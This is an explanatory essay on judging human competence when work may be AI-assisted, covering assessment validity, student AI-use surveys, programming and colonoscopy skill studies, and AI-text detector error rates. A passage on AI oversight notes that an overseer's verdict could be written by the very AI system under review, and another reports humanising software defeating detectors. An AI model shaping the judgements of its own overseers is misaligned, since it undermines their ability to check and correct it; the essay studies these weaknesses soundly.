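# Assessing human competence when any output could be AI-assisted, and lessons for oversight

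## Finished work as evidence of understanding

Assessing competence means judging what people know or can do, usually from something they have produced, such as an essay, a program, a design, or a diagnosis with reasons. The assessor rarely watches the person at work. A teacher reads an essay and infers that the student who submitted it understands the subject, and universities and professional bodies award degrees and licences based on many such inferences. These inferences were never certain, since students could always copy or pay someone to do the work. But people without the relevant ability usually could not produce good work themselves, and getting it from someone else took money or contacts, as well as some nerve.

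Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that write text and computer code on request, lets anyone produce good work with little effort. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a product management course at New York University where students handed in project analyses with clear arguments and appropriate citations, but many could not explain a single decision in their own work when their teachers questioned them in class. Universities have responded with records of how students work, supervised examinations and live questioning. A similar problem arises with people who supervise AI systems, because an AI can also write the judgements they hand in.

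### Where the inference breaks

Specialists in educational measurement treat an assessment as a chain of reasoning. *Generative AI as a Design Variable* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain for science and engineering courses. The assessor starts with a claim about what the student can do, decides what evidence would support it, and designs a task to produce that evidence. For a physics problem with one right answer, the marking rule gives 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the assessor treats a 1 as evidence that the student can solve such problems. AI breaks the chain at the marking rule, because a 1 may now reflect the model's ability rather than the student's, and nothing in the solution shows which.

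Gao and colleagues think AI weakens some kinds of finished work as evidence of understanding more than others. AI can replace the student almost completely in factual recall and standard procedures, but less so in tasks that call for judgement about a new or ambiguous problem. They expect this to change as models improve. An assessor who relies on a task being too hard for AI has to keep checking that it still is.

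Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so it depends on the conclusion as much as on the test. A good report that a student wrote with AI may be fine evidence of aided performance (how well a person does a task with AI available) but poor evidence of unaided competence (what the person can explain or do without AI). The two can move in opposite directions. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a school trial in which practice scores rose with AI while scores on an unaided exam fell.

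Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that assessment should focus on validity, meaning whether a submission represents the student's actual capability. Most public argument about AI and coursework has concerned cheating, which on their account matters chiefly because it undermines validity. An assessor can therefore give no credit for work of unknown origin without accusing anyone. The paper also treats validity as a property of each use of a test rather than of the test itself, so the same essay question can work well in 2019 and fail now. This seems right about what a mark shows, but the argument largely sets aside dishonesty as a wrong in itself, which universities still need to address.

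Whether using AI counts as cheating depends on the rules, but the rules don't change how much the finished work shows about a student's ability. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that much the same use of AI can be legitimate in one exercise and forbidden in another. Suppose two students give an AI the same prompt and submit the same program, one in a course that bans this and one in a course that allows it. Only the first has cheated, but their teachers know equally little about what either student can do.

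### Authorship, understanding and independent ability

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: who made the work, whether the person who submitted it understands it, and whether that person could do it alone.

Before generative AI, people often treated an answer to the question about authorship as an answer to all three, though this was less reliable than they assumed. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from 2021 in which about a third of introductory programming students struggled to explain their own code, even though it passed the automated tests. Those students had presumably written it, perhaps by trying changes until the tests passed.

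Conversely, a student can ask an AI for a program, study it, test it, and end up able to defend every line. Shakiba (2026), in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?*, argues that even a reliable estimate that AI contributed to a piece of work would leave open whether the student understood, checked or adapted it. Shakiba teaches a software-heavy engineering course at the University of Sydney. Students there can delegate much of their project work to AI, so a teacher would learn almost nothing from proof that they had used it.

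Understanding a piece of work is also different from being able to produce one like it. Many people can follow a mathematical proof they could not have found. Igor Chirikov, who studies higher education at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested in an interview with Maya L. Kapoor that students ask themselves whether they could explain the work without the tool, and whether they could do a similar task on their own the next day. A student might honestly answer yes to only one of these questions. A capable programmer who submits AI-written code without reading it, for example, could have done the task alone but does not understand what is in the file.

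Unaided competence includes both explaining and doing, so anyone testing it has to decide which they need. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) separates judging the product, enforcing authorship, and asking whether the learner can answer for work AI helped make. A supervised exam without AI establishes authorship and independent ability together, which is probably why people confuse them. The exam does not show whether the student understands the much larger project they submitted the week before.

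### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a good piece of work used to tell an assessor and how much it tells one now. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 60% of the students in a class understand the material. Of those who understand, 90% produce good work. Of those who do not, 20% produce good work anyway, through luck, copying or a friendly roommate. Write $U$ for "understands" and $G$ for "good work". Then

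$$P(U \mid G) = \frac{P(G \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(G \mid U)\,P(U) + P(G \mid \text{not } U)\,P(\text{not } U)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.54}{0.62} \approx 0.87.$$

In a class of 100, that means 54 of the 60 students who understand write good essays, as do 8 of the 40 who do not. An assessor who reads a good essay can be 87% confident that its author understands, up from 60% before reading it.

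If AI raises the 20% to 90%, the 40 students who do not understand produce 36 good essays, and the others still produce 54. Students who understand then write 54 of the 90 good essays, or 60%. This is the same as their share of all students, so reading a good essay does not change the assessor's estimate of whether its writer understands. The table also includes a middle case, in which half of the students who do not understand use AI this way.

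| Good work among students who do not understand | Share of all work that is good | Chance that the author of good work understands | Chance that the author of poor work understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 87% | 16% |
| 55% | 76% | 71% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | 60% |

The strength of good work as evidence of understanding depends on the ratio between how often students who understand produce it and how often the others do. That ratio starts at 90 to 20, or 4.5, and at a ratio of 1 good work is no evidence of understanding. If both groups produce good work 90% of the time and AI then lifts the rate for students who understand to 98%, the probability that a student with good work understands rises only from 60% to 62%. Stricter marking helps only if the higher standard separates the two groups again. If students learn less because they use AI, the starting 60% probability that a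 student understands falls as well.

The calculation does not include dishonesty. The last column matters to honest students because, in the middle case, most of the poor work comes from people who do not understand and did not use AI, while classmates who understand no better get good marks. *Berkley Professor stops grading homework over AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Richard Borcherds, a Berkeley mathematician and Fields medallist, has stopped marking homework for correctness partly for this reason. He now gives credit for handing the work in on time, which he concedes is "not a very good system".

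### How far students use AI

A real class's place in that table depends on how many students use AI and what they use it for. The Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, surveys UK undergraduates every year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that 88% used generative AI for assessments, up from 53% the year before. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put the figure at 94%, based on 1,054 full-time students polled in December 2025.

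The 94% figure covers any use of AI in preparing assessed work. The most common use was asking AI to explain a concept (61%), which may well leave a student understanding more. A quarter of students had edited AI-generated text and put it into their work, and 12% had put AI text in directly, up from 8% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found a similar mixture at a selective US college, where students who used AI commonly used it both to help with their work and to do the work for them. A teacher cannot tell from the finished essay which way a student used AI, so the essay is weaker evidence of understanding even for students who used AI to learn.

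The largest US study appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Chirikov led it from Berkeley, though press reports often credit it to Cornell University, whose researchers took part. It covered more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. About two-thirds used generative AI, and almost 40% used it at least monthly. At least 9% of users had cheated with it, with a rate of 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. (Some accounts, including Greenwood's, give the 9% as a share of all students.) The survey cannot show whether frequent use leads to cheating or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

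These numbers are almost certainly too low for today. The students answered in spring 2024, and Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey already feels like something "from a past life". The cheating rate was conservative even then, because the survey used an indirect method to encourage honest answers but still relied on students recognising that their use broke a rule. The blog post *Research paper* (2026) summarises a spring 2026 survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher at one unnamed university, where 84% of students used generative AI at least weekly.

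### What has happened to grades

If AI has led more students to produce good work without understanding the material, grades should have risen most where students work unsupervised on tasks that AI does well. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested this on about 507,000 course enrolments at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabuses from just before ChatGPT's release to measure what share of each course's tasks was writing or coding. After the release, the share of A grades rose by an estimated 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding than in courses with none. In the average course, 24% of tasks were writing or coding, so the same estimate implies an extra rise of about 3 points there.

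Comparing courses by how much homework counted is more informative. Chirikov found an effect on A grades close to zero in courses where homework counted for less, and an effect 16 points larger, on the same all-or-nothing scale, in courses where it counted for more. If AI were teaching students more, or if stronger students were moving into these courses, grades should have risen whether a course relied on homework or on exams. The difference is therefore good evidence that AI has been doing students' work for them, but it is indirect because Chirikov had no record of who used AI and no separate test of what anyone understood.

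*From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* reports on a compulsory undergraduate course, with 1,066 students over five years, that switched from a take-home exam where AI was allowed to a supervised exam. The failure rate rose from between 2% and 6% a year to 18.4%. Other things changed at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

Sarne and colleagues had an AI question students at Bar-Ilan University about code they had submitted in a course that permitted AI assistance. Students' scores for explaining their code had no detectable correlation with its quality (−0.07), but correlated with their overall grade averages (0.42). One would expect roughly this pattern if the ratio in the worked example had fallen to about 1. However, AI systems scored both the explanations and the code, and nobody has yet compared those scores with human examiners' judgement.

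### The same inference in AI oversight

AI developers rely on human judgement too. People compare a model's answers during training, look for faults in its work, and decide whether a system is fit to release. An overseer here is a person whose judgement helps to train, approve or stop an AI system or its output. Overseeing gets harder as systems take on work that people cannot reliably judge alone, such as a very long program or a specialised scientific argument. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising such systems, usually by giving the overseer AI help. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an early experiment in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Their performance with the assistant's help was substantially better than the assistant's alone and better than their own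 without it.

An overseer's work also ends in a product: a verdict, a critique, or an explanation of why some output is safe to use. An AI could have written any of these, and in some arrangements that AI could be the system under review. Whoever receives a lucid critique from an overseer is in the same position as the teacher with the good essay, and the same arithmetic applies. The overseer need not have cheated, because AI help is part of the method. This is an argument by analogy, so it does not show how often overseers actually pass on judgements they do not understand. The analogy is also limited, because a teacher wants to know about the student, whereas a developer mostly wants the verdict to be right. If AI-assisted verdicts were always right, the overseer's own understanding might hardly matter, but it does matter when the AI's help is wrong and the overseer has to notice.

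## Studies of understanding and skill after working with AI

If overseers have to notice when AI help is wrong, it matters how well people understand the work they do with AI. Researchers have studied this mostly in programming, where they can test a finished program automatically and then question the person who submitted it. Even before ChatGPT, many students struggled to explain their own working code, according to 2021 research that Sarne and colleagues cite, so a low score from AI users is weak evidence by itself that AI reduced their understanding. The useful studies therefore compare people who had AI with people who had less of it or none.

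### Learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software developers. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, but none knew Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that handle several tasks at once. After a short warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. One group also had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers also encouraged them to work quickly.

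The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred (p = 0.01), which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. Anthropic describes the AI group's scores as 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

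The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. The developers without AI had made more mistakes with Trio during the task and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these mistakes taught them to debug. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that having the assistant lowered the scores. With only 52 participants, the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger than 17 points. The quiz also came within minutes of the task, so it did not measure what either group remembered a month later.

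*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern outside programming. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Those who had asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items per minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Judging them by their performance with AI would have overestimated what they could do afterwards without it. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so some of the difference may come from weaker solvers asking more often.

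### Finding faults in one's own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understood the particular program they had just produced, rather than their general knowledge, which a quiz on a library tests. In its crossover design, every participant worked under every condition, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least the basics of the Java programming language.

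1. The researchers told participants that the study was about code quality, efficiency and how developers work with AI. They did not mention a test of understanding, because people might then have studied the code unusually hard.
2. Each participant read descriptions of three small tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one alone and one with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.
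3. Both programs had to pass the researchers' tests. A participant whose program failed saw an example of the wrong output and tried again.
4. The experimenter then put four faults into each program by hand, for example by shifting a number by one, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. The altered code still compiled. For the third task, the participant received a ready-made program with five faults, so that nobody could rely on a fixed number.
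5. Participants searched all three programs for the faults, without AI or other outside help, and the researchers recorded what they found and how long they took.

Someone who understands a program should notice sooner when part of it no longer makes sense. This test is easy to mark and works the same way for all three kinds of code, which is partly why a similar method can test overseers.

| | Self-written code | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
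|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, estimated by the statistical model | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of found faults that participants put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not reported |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues tested differences in time per fault, which combines speed and accuracy, and adjusted for experience, task and order. People needed 22% less time per fault in self-written code than in code they had written with AI (p = 0.043), and 52% less in the AI-assisted code than in unseen code (p < 0.001). All differences between the three conditions stayed significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They did not separately test the share of faults found, so the drop from 88.5% to 80%, roughly one extra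 missed fault for every three participants, describes only this sample.

The difference between self-written and AI-assisted code only just reaches statistical significance, so it needs replication more than the comparison with unseen code does. It may also partly reflect memory, because people can spot a fault by noticing that a line has changed since they wrote it, without working out what the line does. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that participants who rated their own understanding higher also found faults faster.

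AI still saved a lot of time. Programming took about 14 and a half minutes with AI and nearly 25 without, and the later search for faults took only half a minute longer after using AI. However, each program was a single short function, and some participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the task. The AI was also a fairly small model that the researchers ran on their own computers with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In all ten of the researchers' own trials, its first attempt at the grades task was wrong. Participants therefore had to repair its work, which probably taught them something about the code. A stronger model would give them less to repair, but its code might also be closer to what they expected and easier to follow.

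### Coding agents and larger programs

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a website. Half used a coding agent, an AI system that edits the files itself. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. The experiment compared the effects of handing the coding over to AI with those of doing it with AI's help.

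Agent users built more accurate websites in less time than chatbot users, but knew less about them. When shown two equivalent pieces of code, agent users correctly identified the one from their own program 59% of the time, against 96% for chatbot users. They also did worse when asked what a piece of their code was for (63% against 86%). The groups scored almost the same (74% and 75%) when asked how a given change to the code would affect the website. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not how the code worked. If the second explanation is right, the agent harmed understanding less than the other scores imply, at least for someone who mainly needs to predict what a program will do.

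The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own websites, this time all using the limited chatbot. Agent users started with better code but did not do significantly better. The researchers' analysis suggests that having better code helped them about as much as understanding it less hurt them.

This experiment also shows how AI can make finished work less informative about what students know. Among chatbot users, students who knew more about web programming beforehand built better websites, while almost all agent users built good websites regardless of prior knowledge. Scores on the comprehension questions still rose with prior knowledge in both groups, so the questions revealed differences among agent users that their websites did not.

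Two smaller studies, however, found no clear loss of understanding from AI. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to an existing web application of about 3,800 lines, first without and then with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot they passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). One student passed all 13 tests by copying and pasting Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 15 on comprehension.

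With only fifteen participants, the study can't rule out a moderate effect on understanding in either direction. Everyone also used Copilot second, when they already knew the application better, which may have hidden a loss. The study is stronger evidence that understanding did not improve along with the quality of the work than that AI does not harm understanding.

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) had 21 students add a registration feature to a web application, with or without ChatGPT, and then a similar login feature with no outside help. Average comprehension after the first task was similar, at 0.59 out of 1 with AI and 0.62 without. The researchers then sorted the students into three groups by how much they relied on AI to understand the system, plan the change and carry it out. Eight "AI-steered" students, who could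 not consistently understand or plan without AI, averaged 0.36. Ten "understanding-gated" students, who understood the system on their own but often needed help to write the code, averaged 0.76, and three "self-sufficient" students averaged 0.73.

The large differences between the groups partly reflect how the researchers sorted the students, because they used comprehension results, including sketches of how the system fitted together, to form the groups. Some AI-steered students had also worked without AI in the first task, so their low scores cannot be due only to using it in the experiment. The understanding-gated students' results are more informative. They understood the application about as well as the self-sufficient students, yet only three of the ten finished the first task and none finished the second. An assessor who asked them only for explanations would have overestimated what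 they could do alone.

### Cognitive debt and comprehension debt

Programmers have used the word "debt" since 1992 for the later work created by releasing immature code. Newer terms such as "cognitive debt" apply the idea to understanding, but writers use them inconsistently. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. Oertel and colleagues use it for one person's lack of the understanding needed for a particular task. Other researchers use it for a decline in people's mental engagement and skills, a usage that dates from a 2025 study of brain activity in people writing essays with ChatGPT. A claim about cognitive debt can therefore concern a person's abilities or only the fact that nobody has read a particular file.

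"Comprehension debt" is usually narrower. Alakmeh and colleagues define it as the gap between the code developers can produce with AI and the code they understand. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* extends this to what a person or team can later explain, test, modify and justify. Debt is a reasonable metaphor because a competent developer can close the gap by studying the code. Participants in Oertel's experiment had already closed part of it, since they found faults in AI-assisted code much faster than in code they had never seen.

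People who build AI tools report comprehension debt as a practical problem. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who develop software agents and surveyed another 80. The interviewees described generated code entering their systems faster than anyone could review and understand it. The paper also cites an Anthropic report that its coding agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026.

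One response is to keep good specifications and tests and regenerate the code when necessary, instead of trying to understand all of it. Somebody then has to understand the specifications and tests well enough to know what they leave out. The interviews and survey show that developers worry about the problem, but they do not show how large it is because they do not measure how much anyone understands.

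### Whether experts lose skills they already have

Shen and Tamkin studied developers who were learning something new. Experienced people might instead lose a skill after AI takes over part of it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Some of these growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

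In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% across 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

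A fall of six points could matter to patients, but the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the rate may have been changing for other reasons. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lost skill after using AI, and it treats this one as an early signal.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 mm or more.

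| Examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly raised the less experienced doctors' detection rate while they used it. After the AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level, although for the less experienced doctors this was after adjusting for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, a larger fall that lies below this interval, but the two studies counted different growths in different kinds of patients.

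This weakens the case for a general loss of skill but does not rule one out. Three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually. AI also never improved the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may not have come to depend on it. In that case, the trial was a weak test of whether doctors who do depend on AI lose skill.

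### Never having learned, forgetting and not looking closely

A person who does badly without AI may never have learned the skill, may have lost it, or may not have looked closely at the work. Someone who never learned needs teaching, someone who has forgotten needs practice, and a competent person who skimmed the work may only need time to read it.

Shen and Tamkin's result shows a failure to learn, since nobody knew Trio at the start. AI does not always have this effect on beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) linked training with AI to better results in trainees' later colonoscopies, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors.

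Much of the gap in Oertel's experiment probably arose because participants did not look closely at the AI's code. Ten said they had checked it only superficially, and one summed up the check as "tests pass, zap, done". They could evidently read Java, because they later found most of the faults. Balepur's students did not know they would be asked about their code, so they had little reason to study it while the website was working.

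Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues that suggest warning people about a test can help them remember. Participants who stored information outside their heads did worse on a surprise memory test, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew about the test beforehand. A warning may be less effective when the material is new and time is short. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study knew about the quiz, but those with AI still scored much lower than those without it.

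The Polish colonoscopy result is harder to classify because two explanations fit the same detection rates. Experienced doctors may have forgotten within three months how to spot adenomas, or they may have grown used to waiting for the AI's marker and searched less carefully without it. If the work is a program or a document, an assessor could learn more by giving people time to study it without AI and then retesting them. A large improvement would suggest they had the skill but had not used it.

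### How the style of use changes the result

Averages for "AI users" combine the results of people who asked the AI to explain things with those of people who asked it to do everything. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their AI group and sorted its members into six patterns of AI use.

| How the developer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
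| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with one or two questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Half the AI group therefore scored about as well as the people without AI, or better. The two highest-scoring developers in the AI group worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, except that they then questioned the AI about the code. But two people are too few to show that this works. Participants also chose their own approach, and more capable or more curious developers may both ask better questions and do better in quizzes.

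The other programming studies found similar associations. In Oertel's experiment, participants took longer per fault if more of their final program came from the AI, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. In Qiao's, after writing code, the students who understood the application better went back to look at it about 11 times on average, compared with about twice for the others. Balepur's agent users did better if they accepted changes file by file, which meant reviewing the code more carefully. They still scored below the average chatbot user and knew less about the code than people who had written their own.

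Larger experiments outside programming also suggest that AI's effect on skill depends on whether people use it to get answers or explanations. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among participants who asked for solutions instead of hints. The same paper describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to AI raised unaided scores on supervised tests. Most of the gain lasted a week. It went mainly to people who had used AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

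Given these results, it is hard to defend a general claim that AI use reduces understanding. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* also reports a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of learning in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The average effect of AI was positive, but it disappeared after correcting for journals' tendency to publish favourable results. Results varied so widely between studies that a new study could plausibly find harm, benefit or no effect. There is better support for the narrower claim that people who hand the work to AI often understand it less well than people who do more of it themselves.

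Most of the programming experiments lasted less than three hours, so they cannot show whether small gaps add up over years of work or whether people learn to use AI in ways that protect their skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more of a pattern that the study associates with AI tended to improve more slowly. This did not hold for users linked to teams in two major international contests that forbid AI. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI. The study's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it to replace practice. Practice records alone could not distinguish the two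 groups, and the programmers chose how to work, so talent or motivation may explain part of the difference.

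## AI detectors, declarations and process logs

A university can try to establish how a piece of work was produced without examining the student who submitted it. It can run the finished text through a detector, ask the student to declare any AI help, or have the student work in a program that records each step. These methods appeal largely because they are cheap and scale to large classes. They mainly concern authorship, so using them to judge understanding requires a further inference.

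### How AI-text detectors work

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, assigns a probability to each possible next word. Many detectors run an essay through such a model and measure how well the model predicts its words. A common measure is perplexity, which is low when the words are unsurprising. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does some human writing. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that people who write in a second language may use a narrower vocabulary and that technical fields have standard phrases.

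*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) sorts detectors into three families. The simplest detectors use statistics such as the average probability of each word. "Zero-shot" detectors compare probabilities in more elaborate ways, for instance across two language models, but need no training on examples of human and AI text. Classifiers train on such examples and learn whatever distinguishes the two. Commercial products such as GPTZero and Pangram look for subtle patterns of style and give the teacher a label or a score.

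Schnell also sets out a limit that no detector can beat. Suppose that half of all essays come from people and half from AI, and write $P_H(x)$ and $P_A(x)$ for the probability that each source produces a particular essay $x$. An ideal detector picks the more probable source, so it errs whenever the less probable one wrote the essay. Its average error is

$$\frac{1 - D}{2}, \qquad \text{where } D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_A(x) - P_H(x)\right|.$$

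$D$, the total variation distance, is 0 if people and AI write identically and 1 if no essay could come from both. At a distance of 0.9, even the ideal detector gets 5% of essays wrong. Nobody knows the true distance, and it has no single value, because novelists and chemists write differently and the models keep changing. The formula therefore doesn't show that detection must fail, but an accuracy figure applies only to the kinds of text and writer tested.

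### Error rates in recent studies

The leading commercial detectors now rarely flag writing that involved no AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested two of them on applications that a US master's programme received before applicants could have used ChatGPT. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Each applicant submitted several essays, so the rate per essay was lower. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both detectors correctly classified 200 human texts and all the unedited output of recent models, but a sample of 200 human texts does not rule out a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

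The performance of AI detectors changes sharply when AI edits human writing or when someone disguises AI writing. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Google model produce new versions of 306 research abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. They then put the texts through a "humaniser", commercial software that rewrites AI text to escape detection.

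| Version of the abstract | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, with AI improving the prose | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest AI editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. The figures support this, but the "honest editing" went well beyond correcting grammar. The prompt was to rewrite the abstract and make it sound more human, so some teachers would think detectors were right to flag the results. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the disguised abstracts kept their original meaning, and published abstracts may differ from student essays.

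Zero-shot detectors show a similar drop. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which two of them caught 91–94% of unedited AI text, but only 15–31% of human text that an AI had rewritten. Both detectors' thresholds were set so that they would wrongly flag 1% of human writing.

Some freely available detectors are much worse than the commercial ones. Park and colleagues ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One zero-shot detector, Binoculars, flagged almost nothing, another flagged 25%, and a well-known classifier flagged 93%. After professional human editors improved the English in the same manuscripts, one detector's false-positive rate rose by 7 percentage points and another's fell by 9, although neither the author nor the content had changed. The worst rates may partly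 reflect badly chosen default settings, but a teacher who downloads such a tool will probably use the defaults.

Evidence on whether AI detectors discriminate against non-native writers is mixed. Many people believe they do because of a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 essays from an English-language test. Since then, Schnell has cited a 2024 study in which detectors built for one standardised writing exam showed no such bias, and Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, reported a significant gap only for texts under its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The 2023 figure is out of date for leading commercial detectors used on full-length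 essays, but worry about bias still seems reasonable for short answers or weaker tools. The 2026 paper also describes anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI.

Teachers' own impressions are not a good substitute. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. If shown one essay of each kind, the officers would have picked out the AI essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

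### How many accused students would be innocent

Even a low false-positive rate can produce a worrying share of false accusations. Suppose that 1,000 students each submit an essay and that AI wrote 100 of them. A detector flags 90% of the AI essays and 1% of the other 900, so it flags 90 guilty students and 9 innocent ones:

$$P(\text{innocent} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.01 \times 900}{0.01 \times 900 + 0.9 \times 100} = \frac{9}{99} \approx 0.09.$$

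About one accused student in eleven is innocent. If all 100 AI users put their essays through a humaniser and the detector catches only 4% of them, it flags 4 guilty students and the same 9 innocent ones, so 69% of the accused are innocent. This share also depends heavily on how common AI essays are. In Schnell's example, AI wrote only 1% of 10,000 essays and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both AI and human essays, so 495 of the 590 accused students are innocent.

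The risk of a false flag also builds up over a degree. A student who submits 20 honest essays, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has an 18% chance of at least one if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose style resembles AI writing will keep writing in that style. Most honest students would then face a risk smaller than 18%, while a few would face repeated accusations.

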